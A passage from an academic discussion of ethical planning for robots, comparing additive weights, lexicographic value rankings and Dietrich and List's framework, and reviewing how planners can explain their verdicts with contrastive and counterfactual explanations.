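A value base has the same difficulty. If "never kill" is one of its values, a plan that satisfies it is always better than an otherwise identical plan that violates it, so the two plans in the cousins example can't tie. Both approaches assume that the preference for a feature doesn't depend on the plan's other features.

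Another reply is to choose different features. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. No fixed weight for happiness can express this, because it would have to be both positive and negative. The philosopher Graham Oddie suggested replacing "happy" with "gets what she deserves", a feature that virtuous people have when they are happy and vicious people have when they are unhappy. With a weight of 4 for virtue and 2 for desert, the sum works:

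| Person | Virtue | Desert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Oddie's method requires the features to be independent of one another, so it can't represent some views. One such view is that only the combination of virtue and happiness is worth anything, and the other three combinations are equally worthless. No two independent features have values that add up to this pattern.

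Brown drops the requirement of independence and proves that suitable parts then exist for any values of the four outcomes. Each part is a statement that rules out one outcome. If being both virtuous and happy is worth 3 and every other outcome is worth 0, the statement "she is not both virtuous and happy" has weight −2 and the other three statements have weight 1 each. For a virtuous and happy person, only the three statements with weight 1 are true, so the total is 3. For anyone else, the statement with weight −2 and two of the others are true, so the total is −2 + 1 + 1 = 0.

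These weights come from solving equations backwards from the values of the outcomes, which Brown himself calls reverse engineering, and nobody would arrive at them by thinking about what matters. He replies that he is discussing only whether the numbers add up to the value of the whole, not whether the parts explain it, and that in practice people choose between whole outcomes. A planner also chooses between whole plans, so on this view strange-looking weights are not a problem. But someone has to obtain the weights from people and defend them when a plan goes wrong, and few nurses could do either with a weight of −2 on "she is not both virtuous and happy".

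The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends the view that a thing's value is the sum of the values of its features, although he notes that few people in ethics or economics seem to like it. His argument starts from features that have value in their own right, such as freedom from pain, so it depends on identifying those features correctly.

### Which properties matter, and how they matter

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, offer a way to keep these disputes apart. They prove that two components are enough to represent any moral theory in a very large class. One specifies which properties of the options matter in a given context. The other specifies how they matter, which amounts to an ordering of bundles of properties. Applied to the robot at the door, the two components look like this:

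| Properties that matter | How the planner orders the bundles | Better plan |
|---|---|---|
| arrival, fear | adds up weights | tie |
| arrival, fear | compares level by level | tie |
| arrival, fear, harm used as a means | adds up weights | unlock |
| arrival, fear, harm used as a means | compares level by level | unlock |

Weights and ranks are different ways for the planner to order bundles. When the only properties listed are arrival and fear, the two plans have the same bundle, so any ordering must treat them as equal, whether it uses weights or ranks. The verdict can change only if the list of properties changes.

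Kagan's objection concerns the ordering. Dietrich and List's framework covers both atomistic theories, in which each property contributes separately, and holistic ones, in which a property's contribution depends on the rest of the bundle. A holistic theory can rank the cousins equally and still rank one driver far below the other.

An option's properties can also depend on what else is available. Schwarz, discussing Dietrich and List, points out that people care whether taking a particular biscuit would be polite, which depends on more than the biscuit itself. Having at least 80% of the highest available well-being is another property of this kind. A theory that includes this property can express Brown's 80% rule by ranking every option that has it above every option that lacks it.

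This flexibility has a drawback, which Dietrich and List call the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content". Two theories can agree on every verdict and still differ about the reasons. Suppose one designer forbids lunging because it uses a patient's fear, and another forbids it because the robot might tip over. As long as the robot can only unlock, lunge and move, the two always choose the same plan. But if the hospital buys a more stable robot, the second designer will drop the ban while the first keeps it. Someone who had seen only the old robot's plans couldn't have predicted which designer would drop it.

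### Explaining the verdict

If reasons matter as well as verdicts, it is not enough for weights to select the right plan. This is especially important if, as Jedwabny and colleagues suggest, the need for explanation distinguishes ethical planning. Two formalisms that always pick the same plans may then not be equally suitable.

A lexicographic comparison of plans shows which level decided the choice. When the robot is outside the operating theatre, for example, that level is danger. In the same case, a planner using PDDL3 penalties reports only a penalty of 3 for asking and 12 for using the horn.

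The terms are easy to list, however. The horn's 12 consists of 10 for danger and 2 for annoyance, and the 3 is for the delay. Removing the terms one at a time also shows which ones mattered. Without the penalty for danger, the horn's total would be 2 and it would be chosen. Without the penalty for annoyance, its total would be 10 and it would still be rejected. Danger therefore decided the choice, which is the same explanation as before.

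Jedwabny and colleagues' program, written in answer set programming (a form of logic programming), records the positive and negative utilities of each action separately. They propose using existing methods to trace how it reaches a conclusion. A trace can show that lying counted as −2, but not why that value is justified.

The difference between the approaches is greater when many small penalties add up. Suppose one plan annoys 20 people at a penalty of 1 each, and the alternative does a single harm with a penalty of 15. Removing any one person's annoyance would not change the result, and any 16 of the 20 would have been enough to make the first plan worse. There are 4,845 ways to choose those 16, so the only accurate explanation is that the penalties total 20, which is more than 15.

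Weights chosen only to reproduce a ranking can also mislead. A nurse who reads them as reasons will treat their ratios as meaningful, although nobody decided on those ratios.

A short explanation is not necessarily a good one, though. The robot that takes the 45-minute service tunnel can explain its choice by saying "it is safer", but the difference in risk is one in 10 million. Listing the terms would make it much clearer that something is wrong.

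Krarup and colleagues generate explanations from the principles themselves, and distinguish sufficient reasons from necessary ones. If a plan contains two bad actions, deontology forbids it, and either action is a sufficient reason. The necessary reason includes both, because the plan is permissible only if the robot avoids both. In an example from *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), the badness of lying is both a sufficient and a necessary reason.

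A user can also ask why the robot chose one plan rather than another. The program then builds a plan that fits the user's suggestion, evaluates it by the chosen principle, and compares the result with that for the robot's original plan.

Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations help. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245. Each participant read a robot's verdict on the trolley problem, with a reason based on deontology, utilitarianism or the do-no-harm principle. Some explanations also covered the alternative action. Regardless of their own views, participants then predicted how the same robot would judge the footbridge case.

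People thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing the man if they had read the utilitarian reason, that five saved lives are better than one, than if they had read either of the other reasons. Mentioning the alternative made no significant difference to their predictions.

So people can learn a principle from a single explained verdict and apply it to a new case. This also works when the explanation relies on a total, at least when the total compares five lives with one. The study provides less evidence about longer sums, and it didn't include ranked values or double effect. Krarup and colleagues suggest that for a principle with several rules, such as double effect, the program may have to explain the principle as well as the verdict.

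For the robot at the door, a useful explanation would be "lunging would have opened the door only by frightening the patient". A program can produce this explanation from the counterfactual test by reporting what happens to the plan when the fear is deleted. It can do so whether the designer gave the feature a penalty of 4 or put it at the top of a value base.
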